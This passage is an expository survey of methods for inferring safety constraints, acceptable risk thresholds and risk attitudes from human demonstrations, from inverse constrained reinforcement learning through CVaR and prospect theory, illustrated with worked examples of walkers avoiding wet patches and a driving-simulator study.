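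Some rules, such as checking a mirror before changing lanes, apply to a whole trajectory rather than to a single state or action. In *X-MEN*, Ding and Xue (2022) learn rewards under such rules, for example that a robot must spend at least half its steps inside a given area. They compared their system with several others, including maximum likelihood constraint inference, on simulated grids and on human data from walking around obstacles. All of their system's trajectories obeyed the constraints, while at least 60% of those from the competing methods did not. However, their system receives the constraints in advance, so the gap shows the value of knowing a rule and being able to represent it, and is not an error rate for constraint inference.

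### Dangers that nobody had reason to approach

Inference tends to miss dangers that lie off every attractive route, as it missed the ban on the diagonal move. Such dangers have an F close to 1, so people behave almost the same whether or not they know about them.

Suppose there is a live cable on the floor behind the sofa, and reaching the door that way takes 12 steps. Once the robot has ruled out the direct route, it expects someone who doesn't mind the cable to go behind the sofa only about once in 400 walks. A walk that avoids the cable is therefore almost no evidence that people object to it, even if everyone in the room is terrified of it. It would take around 930 walks, none of them behind the sofa, to favour a prohibition by even 10 to 1.

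McPherson found the same problem in the simulated grid, where three true constraints in the upper half were hard to infer because the planner had little reason to go there. This does no harm while the robot does the same task as the demonstrators. But if someone asks it to fetch a ball from the far side of the sofa, the shortest route may cross the cable. McPherson points out that new tasks also offer a remedy, since a person who demonstrates how to fetch the ball will reveal the constraint. But the demonstration has to come before the robot's first attempt, and the robot needs a way to recognise when it has left the area where its constraints are reliable.

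With a low β, the robot can infer a prohibition from the absence of visits, but only because it assumes that people wander. At β = 0.2, it expects someone who doesn't mind the cable to go behind the sofa on 23% of walks, so nine walks without a visit favour a prohibition by more than 10 to 1. It would reach the same conclusion from those walks if there were no cable. If people plan better than the robot assumes, it will mistake their efficient routes for deliberate avoidance and forbid harmless places that were out of their way.

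This complicates the earlier advice that underestimating people's skill is safer than overestimating it. Assuming a lower β makes the robot slower to infer that a place on the most tempting route is forbidden, but it can make the robot quicker to infer this about a place that only a poor planner would visit. A designer should therefore check whether the inferred constraints still hold when β changes, particularly those far from where people walked.

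### Relaxing the assumptions

Scobee and Sastry's method assumes that the reward and the model of how actions lead to states are known, that the number of states is manageable, and that the person's errors follow the Boltzmann rule. Other methods drop one or more of these assumptions, usually by strengthening another.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents a method that doesn't use a probability model of people's mistakes. If a person chooses the lowest-cost safe trajectory, every lower-cost trajectory to the same goal must be unsafe. The method samples these lower-cost trajectories, divides the space into cells, and looks for a set of unsafe cells that includes at least one cell on each sampled trajectory and none that a person visited. It can do this for several tasks at once if each task's cost function is known.

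For the walk to the door, this means that at least one square on the direct route is unsafe. The method can guarantee that a particular square is unsafe only when no other explanation fits, for example because demonstrations have shown every other square on that route to be safe. These claims are cautious, so a robot that avoids only the squares guaranteed to be unsafe could still enter a dangerous one. Scobee and Sastry object that many sets of squares can fit the demonstrations and the method has no principled way to rank them.

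Chou and colleagues allow for imperfect planning by setting a limit on how much worse a demonstration can be than the best safe trajectory. The person took 6 steps when 4 were possible. If the designers assume people's routes are at most 40% longer than necessary, the best safe route must have more than 4 steps, so the direct 4-step route is unsafe. If they allow 50%, the same walk provides no evidence. Observing more detours like this one does not help, because the method treats the limit as a certainty and does not count how often people approach it, whereas under the Boltzmann rule evidence accumulates gradually.

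Dividing the world into squares is impractical for a robot with many joints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of squares with a neural network that estimates whether a given action is allowed in a given state. A simulated agent first learns to earn as much reward as it can under the network's current constraints. The network then adjusts to allow what the expert did and forbid what only the agent did, and the cycle repeats. Because the agent practises in a simulator, the method does not need a formula for how actions lead to states, but it still needs the reward.

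A neural network could also forbid everything the expert did not do. To discourage this, training penalizes the network for forbidding too much. This penalty replaces the stopping rule, and the designer chooses its strength, as with the KL threshold.

Anwar and colleagues report that the learned constraints also work for simulated agents with different bodies or rewards. Whether constraints transfer this way depends on what the demonstrator was avoiding. A jogger can't stop quickly, so they turn well before the wet patch and never enter the last few squares before it at speed. A robot that learns from the jogger may forbid those squares even though it could stop there safely. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A heavy robot that learns from someone walking slowly may treat a square as safe even though it couldn't stop there in time.

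All of these methods require the person's goal to be known. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops this requirement for people who share the same constraints. It assumes that each constraint limits the average total of some measurable features. If two behaviors satisfy such a limit, so does any mixture of them. The robot can therefore safely do anything whose average feature totals are a mixture of those in the demonstrations.

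Suppose one person hurries past the patch, taking 4 steps with an average of 0.1 wet feet, and another goes around, taking 6 steps with none. If both are acceptable, a robot that picks one of the two routes by coin toss is acceptable too, with 5 steps and 0.05 wet feet on average. This guarantee requires only that the demonstrations were safe, so it holds regardless of why one person was in a hurry or whether either of them planned well.

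The disadvantage is that the robot must treat anything other than a mixture of the two demonstrations as unsafe. It can't take a dry route of 7 steps, for example, even though that route is as dry as the way around. If the designers leave the number of steps out of the features, the route becomes acceptable. Much of what the robot learns therefore depends on which features the designers believe a safety rule could involve.

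Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of behaviour can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions, because any behaviour outside the set is forbidden by some constraints that fit the demonstrations. With enough demonstrations from people with sufficiently varied goals, the robot does as well as if it knew the true constraints. This holds for ideal planners and for noisily rational ones, if the rewards are also weighted sums of the features. They tested the method on grids and in a driving simulation, where it learned to drive safely, while methods based on ordinary IRL often learned unsafe behaviour.

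Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) object in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that a robot limited to mixtures of what it has seen may do very badly on a new task. They also combine several tasks with shared constraints, but assume that the reward for each task is known. Their method is a game in which one learner looks for behaviour that earns a high reward under the current constraint, and the other looks for a constraint that penalises this behaviour as much as possible compared with the expert's.

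With a single task, the second learner can do well by forbidding everything the expert did not do. This is harder with several tasks, because the expert uses different parts of the space in each one. Someone who walks to the window, the bookcase and the door will cross most of the floor. If they never cross the patch, even when it is on the shortest route, the learner can distinguish it from the places they had no reason to visit.

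Identifying the constraint exactly is still very demanding. Kim and colleagues give a condition under which it is possible, but the condition requires as many different expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, or 648 for a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves. Each policy must also belong to a task in which the expert could have earned more reward by breaking the constraint. The researchers consider exact recovery the wrong aim for realistic problems, and instead guarantee that the robot will earn at least as much reward as the expert while being almost as safe, provided the true constraint is among the candidates. Their basic guarantee covers only the task the expert demonstrated, so it does not ensure that the robot will avoid the cable behind the sofa when the task changes.

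Two more recent papers build on these methods. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' approach to train a control barrier function, which a controller can check continually to keep a machine within safe limits. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) learns collision-avoidance constraints for a quadcopter and a swimmer trying to reach a goal. Neither application requires a model of human fear or habit, so success with a quadcopter is weak evidence that a method would correctly interpret a nervous pedestrian's behavior.

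*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) addresses the blind spot more directly. Its method tracks where the constraint is uncertain and chooses starting points and goals for which a demonstration would reduce that uncertainty. In the room with the cable, the chosen demonstration might be a walk from one end of the sofa to the other. If going behind the sofa takes 4 steps and going in front takes 8, a single walk in front is strong evidence that the person is avoiding the space behind it, which hundreds of walks to the door did not provide.

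The most informative demonstrations a robot can request are often those where the easiest route passes through a possible danger. If a person walks around a cable that lies on the shortest path, the robot can infer that the cable should be avoided. But someone who doesn't know the cable is dangerous may step on it, so designers who let a robot choose the demonstrations also have to limit where it can send people.

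## Inferring how much chance of harm a person accepts

Most of the methods in the last section treat a place as either forbidden or allowed, which works when people control where they end up. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) points out that when actions have uncertain results, people can rarely reduce the chance of breaking a rule to zero.

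Suppose the whole floor is as slippery as the simulated grid of McPherson and colleagues. The 1 in 10 chance of slipping is split equally among seven wrong directions, so the chance of slipping in any one of them is 1 in 70. Someone standing next to the wet patch therefore has at least a 1 in 70 chance of stepping in it, whichever way they try to go. If no chance of stepping in the patch is allowed, they have no permitted action on that square, so they must never stand there. But they could slip onto that square from the next one, so they must avoid that one too, and so on across the room. A robot that applied the prohibition this strictly would rule out every path across the floor.

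### Reading the limit from the demonstrations

A chance constraint replaces the prohibition with a limit on probability. For an unwanted state x, it permits an action only if

P(next state is x | present state, action) ≤ ψ(x).

The threshold ψ (psi) is the largest chance of entering x that the person will accept in one step. In the original walk to the door, one step of the direct route has a 1 in 10 chance of ending in the patch, so the person may take that route only if their ψ is at least 0.1.

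A robot doesn't have to try out different values of ψ, because McPherson and colleagues prove that the most likely ψ for a given state is the largest one-step chance of entering it that any demonstrator took. Lowering ψ can only remove actions from those a person may take, so F cannot rise and the demonstrations cannot become less likely. This holds until ψ drops below a chance that somebody took, which makes the demonstrations impossible. The most likely ψ is therefore the lowest one that permits everything people did.

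The robot sets ψ this way for each candidate state and then chooses among them with the same greedy search as before. McPherson and colleagues also set a minimum for ψ so that a person in a neighbouring square always has at least one permitted action. On the slippery floor, the minimum is 1 in 70.

The estimate of ψ depends on the risks people took, regardless of the outcome. Walking past the patch raises it to 0.1 whether the person stays dry or gets a wet foot. On the slippery floor, a person who aims elsewhere but slides into the patch raises it only to 1 in 70, whereas that single slide would rule out a strict prohibition.

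This works only if the robot can tell which way the person was trying to go. A car can record its steering, but a video of a walker shows only where the foot landed. If the robot mistakes the slide for an intended step, its estimate rises from 0.014 to 0.9.

### One careless walk

Because the estimate is a maximum, a single demonstration can determine it. Suppose a person with a limit of 1 in 20 goes around the patch 99 times and once, distracted, walks past it. The estimate is then 1 in 10, twice their real limit, and another thousand careful walks would not lower it. If people lapse on 1 walk in 100, a set of 100 walks has a 63% chance of containing at least one lapse. Larger sets are more likely to contain one, so collecting more data can make the estimate worse.

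The same thing happens when designers pool several experts. If nine people always go around and a tenth always walks past, the robot will attribute the tenth person's limit to all of them. Estimating ψ separately for each person avoids this, but leaves fewer demonstrations for each estimate, which makes the opposite error more likely.

This error makes people look stricter than they are. If a person never exceeds their limit, the estimate can't be higher than the true limit, but it can easily be lower. The person with a limit of 1 in 20 goes around because the only alternative carries a 1 in 10 chance of a wet foot. Any ψ below 0.1 explains this choice equally well, and the method picks 0. If there is also a third route that takes 5 steps and has a 1 in 25 chance of a wet foot, the person will often take it, and the estimate rises to 0.04. To learn ψ accurately, a robot needs to see people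 in situations where each of several levels of risk would save them some effort.

### Many small chances

The chance of harm over a whole task can be much higher than the limit set for each step. Suppose a puddle runs the length of a corridor, and each of 20 steps beside it has a 10% chance of ending in the water. Every step meets the limit ψ = 0.1, but the chance of getting wet at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The robot may have learned that limit from a person who walked past one small puddle and so accepted a 10% chance in total. To keep the total at 10% along the corridor, ψ would have to be about 0.005.

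The limit also applies to each state separately. Suppose the designers divide a puddle into three squares and a step has a 10% chance of landing in each. The chance of a wet foot is 30%, yet the step is within the limit for every square. A value of ψ learned on one grid can therefore permit more or less danger on another, even if the floor and the person are the same.

### What the simulated test measured

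In the simulated test described in the last section, McPherson and colleagues gave every restricted square a true ψ of 0.25. The test shows which restricted squares the algorithm can find, but it can't show whether the method estimates ψ correctly.

A simulated walker enters a neighbouring square with probability 0.9 if they aim for it and 0.014 if they aim elsewhere. Because no action has a probability in between, a walker with a ψ of 0.02 would have the same permitted actions as one with a ψ of 0.25 or 0.8. The 2021 paper also fixed ψ at 0.25 for the candidate constraints, so the algorithm only had to infer which squares were restricted.

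If the researchers had applied their formula for ψ to the simulated demonstrations, it would have given 0.014 for any restricted square that a walker had passed. The true value is 17.5 times as high. The error would not change the robot's behaviour on this grid, but in a room where a shortcut carries a 10% chance of harm, the robot would refuse a risk that the demonstrator would accept.

McPherson writes that fitting these thresholds lets a machine approximate how experts balance risk and reward. The theorem gives some reason to hope so, but the experiment provides no evidence for it. A better test would vary how slippery the floor is, so that demonstrators with different thresholds would take different routes.

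### Limiting the total harm

Another approach is to limit the expected harm over a whole task, as Lindner and colleagues do. Gaurav and colleagues call this a soft constraint:

E[ c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ B.

Here c is the cost of taking an action in a state, and B is a budget. In their example, a strict constraint limits a machine to 3 units of energy on every run, while a soft one limits only its average across runs to 3. Anwar and colleagues define the same kind of budget but set it to zero, arguing that safety constraints are often strict.

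If the designers set the cost at 1 for each wet foot, the person's average cost is an estimate of their budget. The table compares this estimate with ψ for four records of 100 walks to the door. The last column gives the best-fitting penalty for a wet foot, calculated as in the earlier section on noisy planning.

| Record of 100 walks | Estimated ψ | Expected wet feet per walk | Best-fitting penalty at β = 1 |
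|---|---|---|---|
| 100 around | 0 | 0 | No finite value |
| 99 around, 1 past | 0.1 | 0.001 | 66 steps |
| 90 around, 10 past | 0.1 | 0.01 | 42 steps |
| 50 around, 50 past | 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 steps |

A single lapse barely changes the average, but ψ is the same for someone who lapsed once and someone who walks past the patch half the time. The budget also covers the whole task. Walking the length of the corridor has an expected total of 2 wet feet, compared with 0.1 for one walk past the patch.

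But an average doesn't show how the risk is spread. With a budget of 0.05, the quickest permitted plan is to walk past the patch half the time. Someone who refuses any chance above 1 in 20 on a single walk would never do that. Pooling is also still a problem, because the average may not describe anyone in the group. If nine people always go around and one always walks past, their average chance of wet feet is 0.01, but the one who walks past has a chance of 0.1 and the others have none.

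Gaurav and colleagues learn the cost function by alternating between planning and adjusting the costs, much as Kim and colleagues do, but each adjustment must keep the expert's average cost within the budget. They prove that an idealised version recovers the expert's behaviour, provided no other policy earns exactly the same reward. Their practical version simplifies the adjustment and loses this guarantee.

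They tested it on two simulated grids and two tasks in which a cart balances a pole. In all four, the mean squared error in the recovered costs was lower than with Anwar and colleagues' method. The smallest difference was 0.08 against 0.11, and the largest was 0.02 against 0.21. In a slippery version of the grid, a little randomness helped the method recover the constraint, but too much made the recovery worse.

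These results concern where the costs lie, not how much harm the expert accepts. The researchers fix the budget B in advance because doubling both the costs and the budget leaves the rule unchanged, so the learned costs are only relative to that budget. Designers have to decide what counts as an accident, as in the table's example of wet feet, before they can find out how many accidents a person accepts.

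Allowing violations on average also doesn't make the method account for poor choices. If an expert plans badly, Gaurav and colleagues expect their method to find a different constraint that makes the bad plan look optimal. They leave learning from several experts' demonstrations to future work.

One can also turn the constraint into a penalty. Gaurav and colleagues describe a method by Glazier and colleagues that adds a negative reward for violations, which makes runs with violations less likely but not impossible. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) likewise gives different penalties to constraints on actions, states and features. The robot then doesn't discard a constraint after one lapse, but it may treat something the person prohibits as merely penalized. After one lapse in 100 walks, the best-fitting penalty is 66 steps, so the robot would go past the water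 once the way around took 11 steps.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines whether designers could build constraints into the reward and use an ordinary reward-learning algorithm, which would avoid a complicated optimisation with three nested levels.

### Allowing for lapses and small samples

Bayesian methods give each possible constraint a probability instead of choosing one. Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar present such a method in *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They say it can learn from imperfect demonstrations in settings where actions have uncertain results. It can also use fragments of a trajectory. A later paper by Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reduces the computation by inferring constraints in separate parts of the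 environment and then combining them.

Probabilities can help the robot allow for lapses. Suppose the designers assume that a person with a limit below 0.1 forgets it on 1 walk in 100 and then chooses a route as if they had no concern about water. At β = 1, each detour favours the limit over no concern by a factor of 8.3, and each walk past the water counts against it by a factor of 100. Three detours therefore more than make up for one lapse, but if a person regularly walks past the water, the robot will soon infer that they have no such limit.

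The designers still have to choose or estimate the lapse rate. If they set it too high, the robot will treat deliberate risks as carelessness. This matters most for a person who takes a risk rarely but on purpose, perhaps only when they are late.

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) presents a method that learns from ranked groups of demonstrations. A supervisor might put detours in the best group, walks past the patch in the next and walks through it in the worst. The method allows for different degrees of violation, and Papadimitriou and Brown report that it infers constraints of varying severity more accurately than existing methods. Ranking could also help with pooled experts, since the robot would not have to treat the reckless expert's walks as acceptable. However, the result then reflects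 the supervisor's idea of acceptable risk as well as the demonstrators'.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of too few demonstrations. Its method lets designers choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. Subramanian and colleagues object that earlier Bayesian methods return an average constraint, which may be laxer than the true one.

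The method estimates what fraction of people would judge a trajectory safe. It represents its uncertainty about that fraction with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of safe and unsafe examples, and takes a value near the bottom of the distribution as its estimate. With 9 safe examples and 1 unsafe one, the fraction is at least 0.69 with 90% confidence. With 90 safe and 10 unsafe, it is at least 0.85. The robot is therefore strict at first and can relax as demonstrations accumulate. If the constraint is so strict that the robot can't do its task well enough, the designers know to collect more demonstrations or accept less confidence. People who have given few demonstrations look stricter than they are, but the designers can see that the shortage of data may be the reason.

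In tests at 70% confidence, the robot's rate of violating the true constraint fell below 30% in four of five simulated tasks. Subramanian and colleagues treat this as confirming the confidence level, but the two numbers measure different things. A constraint that is slightly too lax could lead to a violation on every run or on none, depending on whether the robot can earn more reward by using the extra freedom. In a separate test with a simulated walking robot, they set the confidence at 80% and increased the demonstrations from 100 to 300. The robot earned more reward, and its violation rate still fell below 20%.

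The method assumes that every demonstration is safe, so if someone absent-mindedly walked past the patch, it would treat that walk as acceptable. The simulated robot tasks used only expert runs that obeyed the constraint, so they don't show what happens when an expert lapses.

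## Inferring how heavily a person weighs bad outcomes

The budget in the last section limits the average harm, and the noisily rational planner also judges each route by its average outcome. A person who judges routes this way is risk-neutral. To them, a 1 in 10 chance of walking 20 extra steps is exactly as bad as walking 2 extra steps for certain. Many people would walk more than 2 extra steps to avoid a 1 in 10 chance of a wet foot, even if a wet foot itself would bother them no more than 20 extra steps. A robot that assumes they are risk-neutral can explain this only by inferring a stronger dislike of water than they have.

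### A wet foot that seems to cost 100 steps

Suppose a wet foot is as bad for a person as 20 extra steps, and they judge each route by the worst fifth of the ways it could turn out. Out of 100 walks past the patch, 10 end with a wet foot. The worst 20 walks are those 10 and another 10 that end dry, so their average cost is 10 steps. Researchers call this number the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 0.2. In general,

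CVaR_α(Z) = the mean of Z over the worst fraction α of outcomes,

where Z is the uncertain cost. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 only the worst outcome counts.

Suppose a robot watches this person as the detour around the patch gets longer, and sees them switch to the direct route once the detour exceeds 10 extra steps. If the robot assumes that the person judges routes by their average outcome, it solves 0.1w = 10 and infers that they consider a wet foot as bad as walking 100 extra steps, five times the true figure.

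The table shows how many extra steps a person would walk to avoid a patch, depending on the chance of a wet foot.

| Chance of a wet foot | Cost of 20, judged by the worst fifth | Cost of 100, judged by the average | Cost of 20, judged by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 5 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 1 in 2 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Certain | 20 | 100 | 20 |

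The robot's mistake makes no difference as long as the chance of a wet foot is 1 in 5 or less, because all the wet outcomes then fit inside the worst fifth. Further walks past similar patches will therefore never reveal it. The robot has to see the person face a higher chance, and a certain wet foot is the clearest case. If the floor is flooded and the person wades through instead of walking 25 steps further, they can't consider a wet foot as bad as walking 100 extra steps. A robot that had never seen this might lead them on a 90-step detour to keep their feet dry.

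This is easy to test with puddles but not with car crashes, because nobody will demonstrate how they drive when the chance of a crash is 50%. When the danger is serious, people choose almost entirely between options with a small probability of harm, where the two explanations are hardest to tell apart.

### Coherent risk measures

CVaR is one example of a risk measure, a rule that turns an uncertain cost into one number. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, assume that people use some risk measure ρ but don't assume which one. They require only that it is coherent, meaning that it satisfies four axioms for any uncertain costs Z and Z′:

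- Monotonicity: if Z ≤ Z′ however chance turns out, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). A route that never costs more than another can't be riskier.
- Translation invariance: ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a. Adding 3 certain steps to a route adds 3 to its risk.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for λ ≥ 0. Doubling every possible cost doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Facing two risks together is no worse than the sum of facing each alone.

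For the person who judges a walk by the worst fifth of outcomes, one patch is as bad as 10 steps, but three separate patches on the same walk are as bad as 22.9 steps rather than 30, because the person is unlikely to step in all three. The ordinary average also satisfies the axioms. A strict limit on the total chance of harm violates them, because a person with a limit of 1 in 20 could accept either of two 1 in 25 risks but not both together.

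A representation theorem gives these axioms a more intuitive meaning. When there are finitely many outcomes, a risk measure is coherent exactly when it has the form

ρ(Z) = max E_q[Z], over all q in P,

where P is a closed, convex set of probability distributions and E_q is the average under the distribution q. In other words, the person acts as if they had a set of plausible odds in mind and planned for the worst of them. CVaR at 0.2 allows the probability of any outcome to be up to five times its true value. In the walk past the patch, P therefore contains every chance of a wet foot from 0 to 0.5. The worst is 0.5, and 0.5 × 20 gives the same 10 steps as before. If P contains only the true odds, the person is risk-neutral. If it contains every possible distribution, they consider only the worst outcome.

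On this floor, the person behaves like someone who mistakenly believes the chance is 1 in 2, but a set of odds can also explain choices that no single belief can. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer to draw from the first urn when a red ball pays $10, and also when a black ball does. No single belief about the second urn justifies both preferences, because the person would have to expect fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black ones among the 100. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a set of odds can explain both. If P includes every possible mixture, the second urn is worth nothing in the worst case whichever colour pays, while the first is worth $5 on average.

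An older model of caution keeps the true odds but makes large costs count more than proportionally. Singh and colleagues object, citing the economist Matthew Rabin, that if this explains even slight caution about moderate losses, it implies absurd caution about large ones. A coherent risk measure avoids the problem because positive homogeneity makes the person equally cautious at every scale. But real people may not be, since they can be relaxed about getting their feet wet and very careful near a river.

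### Caution over many steps

The axioms don't determine whether a person considers the risks of a journey all at once or one at a time. In the corridor where each of 20 steps has a 10% chance of ending in the water, a journey averages 2 wet feet, which is as bad as 40 steps. The worst fifth of journeys average about 4 wet feet, which is as bad as 79 steps. If the person instead plans for the worst fifth of outcomes at each step, they treat every 10% chance as 50% and expect 10 wet feet, which is as bad as 200 steps.

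Singh and colleagues use the step-by-step version, which keeps a person's plans consistent throughout the journey. A robot that makes this assumption about someone who actually considers the corridor as a whole will underestimate their caution. If the person would walk up to 79 extra steps to avoid the corridor, the robot will infer, given that a wet foot is as bad as 20 extra steps, that they judge routes by the worst half of outcomes instead of the worst fifth. It would then expect them to walk only 4 extra steps to avoid a single patch, when they would walk 10.

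### Recovering the set of odds from choices

To infer P for a single decision, Singh and colleagues start with every possible distribution and use each demonstration to rule some out. Suppose a robot knows that a person minds a wet foot as much as walking 20 steps, and sees them walk past the patch when the dry way takes 15 steps. If the chance of a wet foot is q, walking past is as bad as 4 + 20q steps. The person plans for the worst q in their set and still prefers walking past to taking 15 steps, so the set can't contain any q above 0.55. If they walk past again when the dry way takes 14 steps, the limit falls to 0.5.

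In most driving decisions, a driver can steer or brake by any amount rather than choosing between two routes. If the driver chooses the amount that is best for them, a small change can't lower the worst-case expected cost. The robot considers the distributions under which a small change would bring no improvement, and finds the highest expected cost that any of them gives the driver's action. It does this with a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum under linear constraints. The robot then removes from P every distribution that gives the action an expected cost above that maximum.

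If the demonstrations are optimal, the true set stays inside the robot's estimate. With little data, the robot therefore overestimates how cautious the person is. Singh and colleagues prove that the robot's predictions converge to the person's actions as demonstrations cover the possible situations more densely, provided the cost curves upward as the action changes. In a simulated example with three possible outcomes, the estimated set was close to the true one after about 20 demonstrations.

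However, one careless walk past the patch can spoil this estimate, just as it can spoil the estimate of ψ. If the person made that walk when the dry way took only 6 steps, the limit on q would fall to 0.1, and the person would look risk-neutral.

When the costs are unknown too, the program treats each probability multiplied by each cost as a single unknown, which keeps the problem linear. In the walk to the door, it can find that this product is 10, but not whether it is 0.5 × 20 or 0.1 × 100. To separate the factors, the robot needs choices whose possible outcomes differ in cost. The researchers suggest checking whether different corners of the estimated set imply the same costs. In a simulated example with 200 demonstrations, the estimates agreed closely and were near the true values.

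Sequences of decisions are harder because the robot sees only the driver's response to what actually happened. If the car in front brakes, the robot can't observe what the driver would have done had it changed lanes. Singh and colleagues found that the linear program becomes intractable in this case, so they use maximum likelihood instead. They assume that the driver chooses among a limited number of short trajectories u by the Boltzmann rule:

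P(u) ∝ exp(−β τ(u))

τ(u) = ρ(cost of u + smoothed minimum of τ over later trajectories).

These are the soft Bellman equations with costs in place of rewards and ρ in place of the average. The robot adjusts the cost weights and the boundaries of P together to maximize the probability of the observed driving. This allows for occasional mistakes, but the robot loses the guarantee that the true set lies inside its estimate.

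### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tested the maximum likelihood method on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car randomly carried on, sped up or slowed down, with a probability of 0.3 each, or changed lanes, with a probability of 0.1. The participants knew about the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. They practised for about a minute, then drove for one minute to provide training data and another to test the predictions.

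The researchers compared their risk-sensitive model with a risk-neutral one that used the same cost features and the Boltzmann rule but averaged over the true probabilities. For each 1.5-second segment of the test, they measured how much the predicted movement relative to the lead car differed from the real movement. The table shows the percentage by which the risk-sensitive model reduced this error. Negative numbers mean that the risk-neutral model did better.

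| Participant | Distance along the road | Speed along the road | Sideways distance | Sideways speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
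| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 | 22.5 |
| Mean | 10.6 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 9.8 |

Participant 2 stayed about six car lengths behind. The model inferred that this driver put the chance of the lead car slowing down at about 0.5 to 0.85, when the actual chance was 0.3. At one point, when the cars came within four lengths of each other, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted braking, with a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the driver would get even closer. The risk-sensitive model did noticeably worse at four moments in the test, but the cars were then five or six lengths apart and there was little danger. Participant 4 followed at about three car lengths and seemed close to risk-neutral, and the two models predicted this driver's distance and speed along the road about equally well.

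Participant 5 often braked early. According to the model, this driver hardly expected the lead car to slow down but was very unsure how often it would speed up. This is a strange reason to brake, since a lead car that speeds up is moving out of the way. The model predicted the driver's movements well, but the inferred odds may poorly reflect what the driver feared.

The inferred costs for this driver changed in the same direction as in the wet-foot example. The risk-neutral model put 19% of the total cost weight on nearly touching the other car, while the risk-sensitive model put 7% on it. For participant 2, the share was 5% in the risk-neutral model and 9% in the risk-sensitive one. Assuming the wrong attitude to risk can therefore distort an inferred cost in either direction when several costs are fitted together.

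The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the risk-neutral model, which assumed that the drivers knew probabilities nobody had told them. A risk-neutral driver who overestimated how often the lead car braked would also fit that model badly. A risk-neutral model that learned each driver's beliefs would have been a fairer comparison, and would show how much of the roughly 11% improvement came from caution. Predictions of sideways movement improved by about the same percentage, although the main danger was the lead car slowing down, so part of the improvement may come from the risk-sensitive model's greater flexibility.

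A minute of driving may also be too little to estimate P precisely. Chen and colleagues note that in an earlier version of the game, the estimated set for one participant covered almost every possible distribution. Many demonstrations were redundant because they excluded only distributions that the robot had already ruled out. In their method, the robot chooses its own manoeuvres to provoke more informative responses. It predicts which part of the boundary of P the person's response to each manoeuvre would reveal, and favours manoeuvres that would reveal an unexplored part. Chen and colleagues report that the estimates converge faster and vary less with this method.

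A car that used this method on a real road might brake in front of another driver to find out how much braking worries them. This would also change the odds of sudden braking, which the driver is trying to learn. After repeated braking, the driver would have good reason to expect more, and the car could mistake that expectation for caution.

### Prospect theory

The coherence axioms were a proposal for how a rational person should assess risk. Prospect theory, by Kahneman and Tversky, instead describes how people choose in experiments. It assumes that they judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to some reference point, and that they distort both the size of an outcome x and its probability p:

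v(x) = xᵃ for gains, and −λ(−x)ᵇ for losses

w(p) = pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)^(1/c).

If λ is greater than 1, losses matter more than gains of the same size. If a and b are less than 1, each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. If c is less than 1, the person overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. Tversky and Kahneman estimated typical values in 1992, including b = 0.88 and, for losses, c = 0.69. With this c, a 10% chance of a loss gets a weight of 17% and a 50% chance gets 45%.

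Suppose a wet foot is as bad as 20 extra steps, and the person counts every extra step as a loss. A 10% chance of a wet foot is then as bad as losing 2.7 steps for certain, though the average loss is 2. A 50% chance is as bad as losing 8.2 steps, though the average is 10. The person is therefore too cautious about the 10% risk and not cautious enough about the 50% risk. A coherent risk measure cannot produce the second result if its set of distributions includes the true odds, because it uses the worst distribution in the set, which is at least as bad as the true one. A robot that assumes the person is risk-neutral would infer from the 10% case that a wet foot is as bad as 27 steps, and from the 50% case that it is as bad as 16.

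Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, fit curves of this kind to behaviour when the reward is known. They apply v to surprises, meaning the difference between what follows an action and the value the person had given it. The value Q(s, a) of an action is the number at which good and bad surprises balance:

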